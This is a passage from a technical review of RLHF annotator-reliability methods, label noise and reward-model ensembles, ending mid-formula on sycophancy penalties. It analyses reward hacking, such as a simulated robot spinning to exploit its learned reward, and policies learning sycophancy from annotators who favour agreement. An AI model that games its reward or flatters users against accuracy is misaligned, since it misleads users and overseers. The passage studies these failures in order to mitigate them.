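Afzali and colleagues measured success by how often a reward model scored the trained policy's answer above that of a supervised starting model, and they ran each experiment once. The starting models were also trained on different answers, depending on whether a human or the small model had picked them, so the comparison with human labels is partly confounded. The comparison still shows why a gain from RGPO needs a control that discards as much data as RGPO does.

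The failure of the unscaled weights suggests instead that contested pairs are worth keeping. Using these weights was close to training on unanimous pairs alone, and the gain disappeared. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* attributes this to weaker training, since most weights were small. If that is right, the result is little evidence either way.

### Stand-in identities in HelpSteer2

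HelpSteer2 doesn't include annotator identities, so RGPO groups labels by their position in the list. It treats all labels in position 0 as coming from one imaginary annotator, all labels in position 1 as coming from another, and so on up to six. The estimated reliabilities of these imaginary annotators ranged from 0.479 to 0.699.

If people were assigned to positions at random, each position would have the same mixture, and with thousands of pairs the estimates should be nearly equal. The differences between estimates must therefore reflect something systematic. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* found that positions 0 to 2 had higher and less variable scores, while position 5 had the smallest differences between the two answers. The paper takes these patterns as a sign that the stand-ins capture real differences in annotation behavior.

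The pairs could also differ between positions. If contested pairs received extra labels, for example, the last positions would contain mostly close comparisons, and low reliability there would reflect the difficulty of the pairs. Either way, RGPO's largest gains in length-controlled win rate (11.7 points) and on Arena-Hard (20.0 points), both for SimPO on Llama, came from a dataset that doesn't identify its annotators.

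### Reliability judged in advance

RE-PO and RGPO infer reliability from the labels. The workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* instead adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences, given their knowledge and ability to judge. It seems to describe an early version of reliability-aware preference learning (RAPL), a method for training reward models published in 2025.

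A simple way to make such an adjustment is to fix the sensitivity model's coefficient in advance for each comparison. A layperson comparing two doses of a medicine might get a coefficient of 0.2. When the two answers have equal scores, the loss on that person's label has a gradient of magnitude 0.1 with respect to the score gap, compared with 0.5 for someone with a coefficient of 1. The label therefore has little influence even if every other layperson agrees with it. Neither Crowd-BT nor Dawid-Skene could achieve this from the labels alone. However, someone must judge beforehand which comparisons are too hard for which annotators, and any error in that judgment directly affects the learned reward.

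*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* tested the approach in settings where annotators were likely to be unreliable, and found that the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual correctness than those from existing methods. This addresses the complaint that reward models put too much weight on length and on agreement with the user, and a win rate wouldn't show whether that weighting had changed.

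### Win rates from a language-model judge

The main evidence for RE-PO and RGPO is win rates judged by a language model. These are good for detecting breakdowns, such as SimPO's on HelpSteer2, and large improvements over the starting model. Differences of two or three points are harder to interpret. From the choice of prompts alone, a raw win rate near 40% has a standard error of up to 1.7 points with 805 prompts and about 2.2 points with Arena-Hard's 500 queries.

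Training also adds variation. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* lists only one random seed, but its tests of $\lambda$ give an idea of how large this variation is. Raising $\lambda$ from 2.5 to 3 lowers the weight of a unanimous pair from 0.69 to 0.66 and leaves that of an even split at 0.50, so the two training runs are almost the same. The length-controlled win rate still rose from 36.4% to 39.1%, which is about as large as RGPO's entire gain over DPO in this setting.

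Changing the judge helps guard against the quirks of a particular model. When DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp judged the MultiPref policies, RE-DPO still beat DPO, by 40.4% to 36.3% on Llama and by 32.9% to 30.2% on Mistral. The gain is therefore unlikely to depend on one judge, but two judges can share a bias. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for one such bias, which is response length, and the effect can be large. For SimPO on Llama and HelpSteer2, the correction raises the win rate from 12.3% to 28.6%. AlpacaEval 2 makes no similar correction for a confident tone or for flattery.

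A judge that shares the annotators' taste can prefer the worse policy. Suppose two policies give equally good answers to nine prompts in ten. On the tenth, one gives a confident wrong answer and the other a cautious correct one, and the judge picks the wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate policy then loses by 49% to 51%, so an annotator model that corrected for a preference for overconfident answers would look slightly harmful.

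The published win rates also describe each policy only once, after training. A policy that beats DPO after a short run can still show more reward hacking under stronger optimization.

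## Whether modeling annotators reduces reward hacking

Annotator models can reduce reward hacking only if wrong labels distort the learned reward, optimization exploits that distortion, and modeling annotators removes more of it than a robust loss would. There is good evidence that label noise can make reward hacking worse. Few experiments compare annotator models with other remedies on true reward, and those discussed below all use simulated robots and simulated annotators.

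### Random flips preserve the order

Suppose an error-free annotator would prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and random errors flip labels at a constant rate $\varepsilon$. The observed label then favors A with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

At a flip rate of 25%, a probability of 95% becomes 73%, and one of 73% becomes 62%. Every probability moves toward 50%, but none crosses it as long as the flip rate is below one half, so with enough labels on a pair, random flips never make the worse answer look better. Best-of-n sampling depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward that ranks all answers correctly picks the same answer as the true reward.

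A reward fitted to many pairs at once can still get the order wrong, because flipped labels compress large gaps more than small ones. At a flip rate of 25%, a gap of 1 between two directly compared responses shrinks to 0.47, a gap of 4 shrinks to 1.05, and no gap can exceed 1.10. Suppose A is 4 points better than C, and annotators compare the two directly. B is 3 points better than C, but annotators never compare B with C directly. They compare both with D, which is halfway between them. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model then ranks B above A, because it puts B 1.32 above C and A only 1.05 above C.

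This distortion can't happen if every item is compared with every other item equally often, because the Bradley-Terry model then ranks items by their number of wins. In reward modeling, answers are linked through shared features, and nothing keeps those links balanced. But correcting the distortion doesn't require annotator identities, because the one-annotator Crowd-BT likelihood accounts for the compression if it uses the right noise rate.

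### What identities are worth when assignment is random

If each annotator $k$ has their own flip rate $\varepsilon_k$ and comparisons are assigned at random, the labels on any pair flip at the average rate, so the formula above still holds with that average in place of $\varepsilon$. If the average is below one half, a robust loss that uses it learns the same ranking from unlimited labels as a model with a separate rate for each annotator. Knowing who gave each label only reduces the number of labels needed to learn that ranking.

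In a sensitivity model, the crowd has to be better than chance at every gap between the two answers. For example, if two of three annotators have a coefficient of 0.2 and the third has −1, the crowd usually picks the worse answer on close comparisons and the better one on easy comparisons.

How much it helps to know who gave each label depends on the kind of bad annotator. Suppose four annotators with known reliabilities judge close pairs. If three are reliable and one guesses, knowing who gave each label helps as much as having about a third more labels. If the fourth reverses every answer instead, it helps as much as having four times as many labels, because the model can flip the reversed labels back.

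Even if modeling annotators extracts more information from the labels, it may not raise the true reward by much when labels are plentiful. In the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, the highest true reward grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If better information counts like extra labels, going from 100,000 labels to the equivalent of 400,000 would give about a fifth of the improvement that their fitted curve shows between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the mixture of annotators with 5% and 45% noise, where knowing who gave each label was worth 64% more labels, the gain from 100,000 labels would be only about 7% of that same 600-to-300,000 improvement.

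### When weak annotators share a subject

Random assignment matters because it spreads the errors evenly. Suppose half of all comparisons are about law and half are casual conversation. The longer answer is better in 80% of the legal pairs and 30% of the casual ones, or 55% overall. The legal annotators flip 40% of their labels, and the others flip 5%. The labels then favor the longer answer in 56% of the legal pairs and 32% of the casual ones, or 44% overall. A reward model that gives length the same weight in both subjects learns to favor shorter answers, even though every annotator is better than chance.

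Correcting for the average noise rate moves the estimate from 44% to 39%, further from the true 55%. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan's unbiased correction would restore the 55% if it used each annotator's own noise rate. Crowd-BT would lower the estimate further, to 32%, because it gives more weight to reliable labels, which here are mostly about casual conversation. Annotator identities provide the information needed to fix the problem, but a method that uses them for efficiency can shift the reward toward the subjects that annotators label reliably.

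A reward model that can distinguish the two subjects avoids the reversal. It still learns smaller reward gaps between legal answers, so a policy trained with the same KL penalty on both subjects will improve less on legal questions than it should. The annotator model can correct this only if it has evidence that the legal annotators are weak, such as their labels on other subjects or on gold questions.

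### Accuracy under flipped labels

In 2024, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* tested how much flipped labels hurt reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, using four public datasets. It concluded that performance stays about the same until 30 to 40% of labels are flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept 92 to 95% of their best accuracy on UltraFeedback and the Chatbot Arena data, but 79 to 93% on HH-RLHF.

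These percentages understate the loss, since guessing already gives 50% accuracy. A model that keeps 90% of its best accuracy of 70% scores 63%, so it has lost about a third of its lead over guessing.

As noise increased, the predicted probabilities moved toward 50%, as expected from the formula for random flips. Flipping labels also improved calibration, which measures how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. With 30% of labels flipped, the calibration error on UltraFeedback fell from 0.183 to 0.086, which suggests that the model trained on the original labels was overconfident.

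These results support order preservation for pairs like those in the training data. They don't show what happens when a policy is optimized for high scores and produces answers unlike any that annotators compared.

### High accuracy and poor policies

Experiments from 2022 had already shown that the two can come apart. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models for simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons with no labeling errors. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

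| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun instead of reaching the target. Faster joint movement was weakly correlated with higher rewards in the training data, and the policy exploited this by moving the joints faster than in any training example. The learned reward was 45.0 for the spinning policy and 3.4 for the policy that reached the target. Every label was correct, so modeling annotator reliability could not have prevented this.

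Tien and colleagues then added several kinds of noise. Some simulated users chose randomly according to the Bradley-Terry model, some flipped 10% of their labels, some gave less weight to the early part of a movement, and some skipped pairs in which both movements were bad. Test accuracy stayed high while the policies' true performance fell sharply. Under Bradley-Terry noise, fewer than 3% of labels were wrong, but in one test with this noise, performance got worse as the dataset grew from 7,140 to 52,326 comparisons.

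Noise did the most damage when the reward model also received irrelevant features, such as the angles of the robot's joints. In the feeding task, Tien and colleagues estimated how far the policy moved from the situations in the training data. Bradley-Terry noise raised this divergence from 4.7 to 13.2 with irrelevant features, but only from 7.0 to 8.0 without them.

They also measured the distance between learned and true rewards in the feeding task, with irrelevant features included. The reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from clean labels in situations covered by the training data (0.136 against 0.165), but further from it in situations that policies reached during training (0.164 against 0.130). These are averages over three runs, so the exact differences are uncertain, but they show how a reward can do better on test pairs and still be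 less accurate in the situations a policy reaches while optimizing it.

Label noise weakens the evidence about the true reward, so it probably makes it harder to rule out an irrelevant feature that merely correlates with that reward. Even unlimited labels on the same kinds of pairs might not help if the feature and the true reward always change together in those pairs.

An annotator model would have had nothing to correct in the Bradley-Terry case, because a user who follows Bradley-Terry exactly has a quality of 1 in Crowd-BT. Crowd-BT could account for the users who flip 10% of their labels, but a robust loss could too, because those users all have the same flip rate.

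### Ensembles under label noise

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao, Schulman and Hilton with label noise added. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for humans and labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. The researchers reversed 25% of the labels in one version of the data, then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against smaller proxy reward models.

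Coste and colleagues' results connect random label errors directly to reward hacking in language models. With clean labels, they found it hard to observe any decline in the gold score, even when best-of-n sampling chose among 12,500 answers, so they used noisy labels to make the decline visible.

Their remedy was an ensemble of five reward models, trained on the same labels but with different random seeds. An ensemble can use the members' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

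$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} r_i - \lambda \operatorname{Var}(r_1,\dots,r_5)$$

Suppose four members give an answer 2 points and the fifth gives it 7, while all five give another answer 2.5. The first answer has the higher average, 3 against 2.5, so a policy that maximizes the average will exploit the fifth model's mistake. Ranking by the lowest score puts the second answer first, and so does ranking by the penalized average, which is 1 for the first answer at $\lambda = 0.5$.

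With best-of-n sampling, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with single reward models. Averaging still led to reward hacking when labels were noisy, but the two cautious methods did not. With reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced hacking but needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to prevent it. A single reward model trained on noisy labels needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. The ensembles still helped when Coste and colleagues tried 35% noise.

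The ensemble members disagreed much more at the start with noisy labels than with clean ones. Random errors seem to leave the reward poorly determined for some answers, so each member scores those answers differently. An ensemble can therefore avoid some effects of bad labels without knowing which labels are bad or who gave them. But all members learn from the same labels, so they can agree on a mistake that annotators make consistently. An annotator model has to improve on the ensemble to justify the extra data it needs.

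A later paper by Eisenstein and colleagues (December 2023), which Aouad and colleagues cite, concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it.

In their 2026 scaling study, Aouad and colleagues used a much larger gold model, with 70 billion parameters, and best-of-n sampling from up to 8,192 answers. Their theory gives the same upper limit on true reward with and without Bradley-Terry noise, but the gain it guarantees is smaller when labels are noisy. For the two sizes of reward model tested with both kinds of labels, the square-root-log curve explained 95 to 96% of the variation with noisy labels and about 99% with clean ones. The researchers suspect that more comparisons are needed to average out the noise.

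This fits the view that random noise increases the number of labels needed but doesn't change what can be learned. However, the theory treats the rewards of different answers as independent random numbers, so it has no irrelevant features that could mislead the reward model. Tien and colleagues found that removing such features greatly improved the policy in the reaching task. Their noisy labels came from a simulated annotator whom Crowd-BT would rate as perfect, so the study doesn't show how much annotator models would help.

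### Two reward models from 2026

Some newer methods aim to resist label noise and reward hacking together, without using annotator identities. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the reward from a limited set of factors. Their model, BNRM, converts each answer into a list of factor strengths, none of which can be negative, and multiplies them by weights that are the same for all answers:

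$$r(x,y) = \sum_j \theta_j(x,y)\,\Phi_j$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the strength of factor $j$ in the answer and $\Phi_j$ is its weight. Training treats both as uncertain quantities and pulls most of them toward zero. This is meant to remove the weight from factors such as length, which predict the labels only some of the time.

Duan and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on 40,000 comparisons and flipped 10 to 40% of the labels. With 40% flipped, BNRM improved accuracy by up to 16.7% over the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and performed about as well as that model did with 10 to 20% flipped. In a test where the wrong answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.488 to 0.123.

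BNRM's scores also kept tracking a gold reward during best-of-n sampling, while the ordinary reward model showed reward hacking as optimization increased. The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker. A policy trained on BNRM's reward won 50% of comparisons with its starting model on Arena-Hard and lost 22%. Two human experts judged 50 pairs and preferred the trained policy 51% of the time and the starting model 31%. These results show that training helped, but a policy trained on an ordinary reward might also have beaten the starting model.

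Pan and colleagues instead remove suspicious labels during training. Their method, SelectiveRM, matches labeled answers with the reward model's predictions for similar answers. A match gets a higher penalty if the texts differ in meaning or the label differs from the predicted score. The method makes the matches with the lowest penalties until it has used a set share of the data, and leaves out the rest. In a small synthetic example, using 60% of the data excluded every wrong label.

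SelectiveRM assumes that similar answers deserve similar labels. This works for isolated labeling mistakes, but an expert who notices a small, important error will give very different labels to two answers that look almost the same. The method is then likely to discard the expert's label. Knowing which annotator gave each label could help, because the expert's record on other comparisons would be a reason to keep the label.

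### True reward in simulated robots

Hosseini and colleagues trained policies on three robot tasks with TriTrust-PBRL, which learns a positive or negative coefficient for each annotator, and measured the policies' true performance. They compared TriTrust-PBRL with three methods that don't use annotators' identities. PEBBLE, on which TriTrust-PBRL builds, treats all labels alike. RIME filters out comparisons that look wrong, and MCP creates extra training comparisons to dilute corrupted labels. Four simulated annotators labeled separate pairs of movements, and the results are averages over ten runs.

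When one of the four annotators reversed every preference, TriTrust-PBRL did much better than RIME, PEBBLE and MCP. In Sweep-Into, where a robot arm sweeps a puck into a hole, it succeeded about 85% of the time. RIME reached about half that rate, and PEBBLE and MCP stayed near zero. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded every time. In Cheetah-Run, where a simulated animal has to run fast, TriTrust-PBRL reached a true reward of about 800, while none of the other three exceeded 570. In the third task, opening a door, its success rate stayed high, while PEBBLE's fell sharply.

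When the fourth annotator guessed instead, the gaps between methods narrowed. All the methods learned Sweep-Into, and TriTrust-PBRL started more slowly than RIME before overtaking it. In Cheetah-Run, its advantage appeared only in the second half of training. This matches the information calculation, in which knowing which annotator gave each label is equivalent to having four times as many labels when one annotator is reversed, but only a third more when one guesses.

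PEBBLE's failure on Sweep-Into also shows that order preservation can be of little use in practice. If one annotator in four is reversed and comparisons are assigned at random, 25% of labels are flipped, so with unlimited labels PEBBLE should have learned the right order. But these methods collect labels while the policy is training. If the early reward is poor, the policy produces unhelpful movements, and annotators compare those movements next.

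Hosseini and colleagues used a fourth task, Walker-Walk, to test how the number of labels matters. They ran TriTrust-PBRL with five annotators and between 500 and 5,000 comparisons. With two reliable annotators and three guessers, the true reward after 500 comparisons was 263. Replacing one guesser with someone who reversed every answer raised it to 533. Across four such pairs of crowds, the replacement added an average of 98 points at 500 comparisons and 36 at 1,000, and the difference disappeared by 3,000. Reversed labels can therefore improve training with an annotator model, mainly when labels are scarce. In crowds where reversed annotators outnumbered reliable ones, extra labels didn't bring the same improvement.

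The Walker-Walk experiments also compared two annotator models. With two reliable annotators, two guessers and one reversed annotator, TriTrust-PBRL reached a true reward of about 950. A version that used Crowd-BT's formula, which Hosseini and colleagues call Dawid-Skene, reached about 850 and then fell to about 700 near the end of training. Both formulas describe these five annotators perfectly, so the difference must come from how the methods fit the parameters. Fitting also had a large effect within TriTrust-PBRL, which stalled at about 550 without the extra weights that suppress annotators with small coefficients.

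These experiments are the closest to a test of whether annotator models reduce reward hacking, but they don't include a loss that corrects for a known or estimated average noise rate. RIME and MCP target errors in individual comparisons, and Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that neither method was built for reversed annotators. The true reward alone also can't distinguish a policy that exploits errors in its learned reward from one whose learned reward is too weak to learn from. PEBBLE's success rate on Sweep-Into stayed near zero instead of rising and then falling, which is consistent with either explanation.

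### Combining votes before learning the reward

In Crowd-PrefRL, every annotator judges every pair, and the method combines their votes into one label before training the reward model. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, estimate the weight of each vote from how often annotators agree. Code a preference for the first movement as $+1$ and for the second as $-1$. If errors are independent and either movement is equally likely to be better, the average product of two annotators' labels is

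$$\mathbb{E}[f_i f_j] = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

where $p_i$ and $p_j$ are their accuracies. A table of these products for all pairs of annotators has a simple structure, and its leading eigenvector gives each person a weight roughly proportional to $2p_i - 1$. An annotator with 90% accuracy gets about four times the weight of one with 60%. This is the cautious weight that Berend and Kontorovich study for small samples, multiplied by two.

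Chhan and colleagues simulated crowds of 7, 11 and 15 annotators, most of whom made errors on 15 to 40% of comparisons. The weighted vote had a lower error rate than the majority vote in about 90% of crowds, usually by up to four percentage points. The advantage was larger when the annotators' error rates differed more.

Chhan and colleagues then trained policies on labels from two crowds of 15 annotators. In one crowd, weighting the votes reduced label errors by about four points compared with majority voting, and the resulting policies earned a higher true reward on all three robot tasks. On two of the tasks, they came close to policies trained with perfect labels. In the other crowd, the two voting methods were about equally accurate, and weighting made little difference to the policies. They suggest that a small improvement in labels compounds, because a better reward leads to better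 movements for annotators to compare next.

The researchers left out the best two and the worst two of ten runs and averaged the other six. They chose the first crowd because they expected weighting to help there, so the result shows that better labels can lead to better policies, but not how often they will. The method uses 15 labels for each pair, and the Crowd-BT simulations suggest that spreading the same number of labels over more pairs would have been more efficient.

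Weighted voting can also reveal groups with different goals. In a test with a simulated hopping robot, 11 annotators preferred speed and 4 preferred height. The weights separated the two groups early in training but not later, because the robot had learned to do both and the groups no longer disagreed about which movement was better. Whether labels can reveal a minority therefore depends on the policy's behavior as well as on the annotators.

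### A direct comparison

Coste et al. and Aouad et al. measured how the gold reward changes with optimization, but their labels didn't identify the annotators. Hosseini et al. and Chhan et al. modeled annotators and measured the true reward, but their reward models kept learning from new labels while the policy trained. Their curves therefore show progress over time, not the effect of optimizing harder against a fixed reward model.

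To test whether modeling annotators reduces reward hacking, researchers could label a fixed dataset with a gold model, assign each label to a simulated annotator, and corrupt it according to that annotator's reliability. They could then train three reward models on these labels: an ordinary one, one with a robust loss, and one with an annotator model. For each, they could plot the gold reward as a policy is optimized further against it. Retraining the annotator model with shuffled identities would show how much of any gain comes from knowing who gave each label. An ensemble trained on the same data would show whether a method without identities does just as well.

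If annotators get comparisons at random and their average flip rate is below one half, the annotator model's advantage over a well-tuned robust loss should shrink as the dataset grows. If weak annotators are concentrated on one subject, the difference could persist, and the annotator model might do worse than the robust loss.

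## Shared errors and sycophantic annotators

Annotator models treat agreement between annotators as evidence that a label is right. When many annotators share an error, making it on the same comparisons for the same reason, the wrong label therefore looks correct. Sycophantic annotators, an important case, favor the answer that agrees with or flatters the user even when it is worse. A policy can easily learn from their labels to agree with everyone.

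### Where the likelihood uses independence

Let $y_j$ be the better answer in pair $j$ and $z_{kj}$ the label from annotator $k$. Conditional independence means that

$$P(z_{1j},\dots,z_{nj}\mid y_j)=\prod_{k=1}^{n}P(z_{kj}\mid y_j)$$

The E-step of Dawid-Skene multiplies the probabilities of the individual labels. Taking logarithms turns this product into a weighted vote, where each label adds its annotator's full log-odds even if many others made the same choice for the same reason. Crowd-BT and the sensitivity models also multiply the label probabilities, given the scores and the annotators' parameters.

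Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time and always give the same label because they follow the same habit. Their three labels carry no more information than one, so their shared answer is right 80% of the time. The model treats the labels as independent, so it multiplies odds of 4 to 1 three times and gets 64 to 1, a 98.5% probability that the answer is right.

### Two accurate annotators and three sycophantic ones

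Suppose five annotators label the same 100 pairs. Two always pick the more accurate answer, which we take to be the true preference. The other three always pick the answer that agrees with the user. On 60 pairs the user is right, and all five choose the same answer. On the other 40 the user is wrong, and the vote is three to two for the wrong answer.

Starting from the majority vote, the first M-step counts how often each annotator agrees with the majority:

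| Annotators | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two who judge accuracy | 100% | 60% |
| Three who favor agreement | 60% | 100% |

If we cap the accuracy estimates at 99%, each sycophantic annotator has a weight of 4.60 and each accurate one has 0.41. On a disputed pair, the E-step then gives the wrong answer a probability of 99.9998%. The next M-step returns the same accuracies, so the algorithm has converged. The sycophantic annotators still rank higher if every annotator also picks the other answer by mistake 10% of the time, with first estimates of 88% for them and 67% for the accurate annotators.

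EM would stay at the right solution if started there, but the wrong one fits the labels better. The wrong solution treats the majority as correct and so attributes 40 errors to each of two annotators, whereas the right one attributes 40 errors to each of three. The labels are about $10^{29}$ times as probable under the wrong solution, and collecting more pairs of the same kind increases this ratio. By contrast, Crowd-BT's mirror-image solutions fit the labels equally well.

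### The effective number of votes

If $n$ annotators' errors have the same variance and an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is $1+(n-1)\rho$ times what it would be if the errors were independent. The panel therefore carries as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent votes. With a correlation of 0 this is $n$, and with a correlation of 1 it is a single vote. Adding annotators with the same correlation can never raise it above $1/\rho$. The three sycophantic annotators in the example count as one.

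To measure $\rho$, we need to know the right answers. If we used the majority vote instead, the three sycophantic annotators would appear to make no errors, and the two accurate ones would appear to make the same 40 mistakes.

In May 2026, Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this for nine AI judges from seven model families. The main task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the right answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli also tested the judges on RewardBench, a set of pairwise preferences with known answers:

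| | Sentence pairs | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 92.7% |
| Votes weighted by accuracy on known answers | 72.2% | 92.7% |
| Predicted majority vote with independent errors | 94.0% | 99.5% |

Dawid-Skene did slightly worse than the majority vote on the sentence pairs and no better on RewardBench. Even weights computed from the correct answers barely helped. When all nine judges gave the same label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened about once in 5,000 cases. Using judges from different companies didn't prevent shared errors, since the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different model families. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number of independent judges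 to 1.94.

Kohli estimates that human panels have 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but this comparison favors people because it used the answer of a human majority as the right answer. Any error that most people share therefore counted as correct.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) found the same problem with different judges. Ten judges, made from five open-weight models with two prompts each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, so they amounted to about 3.5 effective votes. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at about 92% on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they amounted to only 1.4 effective votes.

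Hossain and colleagues then tested whether judges significantly preferred the better answers in samples of 100 pairs. In one RewardBench category, the preference was significant in 79% of samples under a test that counted all 1,000 votes as independent, and in 52% under a test that counted each pair once. In 28% of samples, only the first test was significant. This happened in 22% of samples from another category and at most 2% in two more. The preferred answers were better according to the benchmark, so the first test's conclusion was correct, but it overstated the evidence.

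The accuracy of a majority vote can't be inferred from the effective number of votes. The three frontier judges reached 93.3% accuracy with 1.4 effective votes, while a mixed panel of eleven judges reached 91.5% with 3.8. When Hossain and colleagues concentrated errors in a small group of judges, the average correlation could fall while the majority vote became less reliable.

### Do people prefer answers that agree with them?

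Sharma and colleagues analyzed existing human preference data in 2023. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) reports that, in this analysis, people were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

Newer experiments put people in the position of the user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality than other responses and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant. Asked which one they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, against the 33% expected by chance. Those who did were more likely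 than the others to say their chosen assistant had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice.

People seem to want agreement only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared five levels of response to personal and workplace conflicts, from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings were higher for neutral or affirming responses than for critical ones, but fell for the two most sycophantic levels.

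Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same language model four sets of instructions and had about 400 people discuss policy or revise emails with it. An "objective" version, told to put accuracy before agreement, held on to correct answers much better when a user pushed back, with 81.9% accuracy compared with 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the most sycophantic version. But people found it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They didn't rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary model, which already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark.

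Together, these studies suggest that people penalize disagreement more consistently than they reward flattery. This pattern could still mislead a reward model. If the training pairs mostly compare critical answers with mildly supportive ones, the model may learn that more support is always better and give its highest scores to extreme flattery that people would dislike.

The participants also judged replies to their own prompts, while paid annotators often judge replies to someone else's. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to prefer the answer that shares it. PRISM collects its labels from the people who wrote the prompts.

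### How the bias reaches the policy

Shapira and colleagues study prompts that contain a false belief. Let $A=1$ if an answer endorses the belief and $A=0$ if it corrects it. A policy trained fully under the KL penalty multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The share of agreeing answers therefore changes by

$$P_{\pi}(A=1)-P_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(A=1)=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\,e^{r/\tau}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\tau}\big]}$$

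where the covariance and the average run over the starting model's answers. Training increases sycophancy on a prompt exactly when this covariance is positive.

Under weak optimization, where $\tau$ is large, $e^{r/\tau}$ is close to $1+r/\tau$. If $q$ is the starting share of agreeing answers, the change is approximately

$$\frac{q(1-q)}{\tau}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[r\mid A=0]\Big)$$

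The sign of the change depends only on the mean gap, the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers. The change is close to zero if the starting model almost never endorses the false belief.

Strong optimization can increase sycophancy even when weak optimization reduces it, because the effect of strong optimization depends on the highest-scoring answers of each kind. Suppose every correcting answer scores 0.5, while 5% of agreeing answers score 3 and the rest score 0. Agreeing answers average only 0.15, so weak optimization reduces sycophancy. But training raises the odds of agreement by about 18% at $\tau=1$, and at $\tau=0.1$ almost every answer agrees.

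The mean gap comes from the labels. If annotators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and there is enough data, the gap equals the average log-odds with which they prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one. A preference of 62% gives a gap of about 0.5. With a KL coefficient of $\tau=0.1$, a uniform gap of that size multiplies the odds of agreeing by

$$e^{0.5/0.1}=e^{5}\approx 148$$

A model that endorsed false beliefs 10% of the time before training would do so 94% of the time afterward, and one that started at 1% would reach about 60%. At $\tau=1$, the odds of endorsing them would rise by a factor of only 1.6.

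A majority preference for agreement doesn't always produce a positive mean gap. Suppose one in ten correcting answers is excellent, and annotators choose the agreeing answer 1% of the time against those and 60% of the time against the rest. They prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons, but the average log-odds of choosing it are −0.09, so the mean gap favors correction.

An annotator model can widen the reward gap, as it did with brief and thorough answers. Once Crowd-BT estimates that the sycophantic annotators are 100% reliable and the accurate ones 60% reliable, the labels on disputed pairs no longer limit the size of the gap.

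To see how common a positive gap is in practice, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a tentative wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on about 30 to 40% of prompts. As $n$ grew, best-of-$n$ sampling made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

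In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model too sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's own explanation, which is that training put too much weight on short-term preference signals. That fits the mechanism, but a company's explanation of one incident can't separate the effect of the labels from that of other training changes.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty $\lambda A(x,y)$ from the reward on prompts that contain a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in sycophancy is

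$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\;\tau\log\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\tau}\mid A=1\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\tau}\mid A=0\big]}\right\}$$

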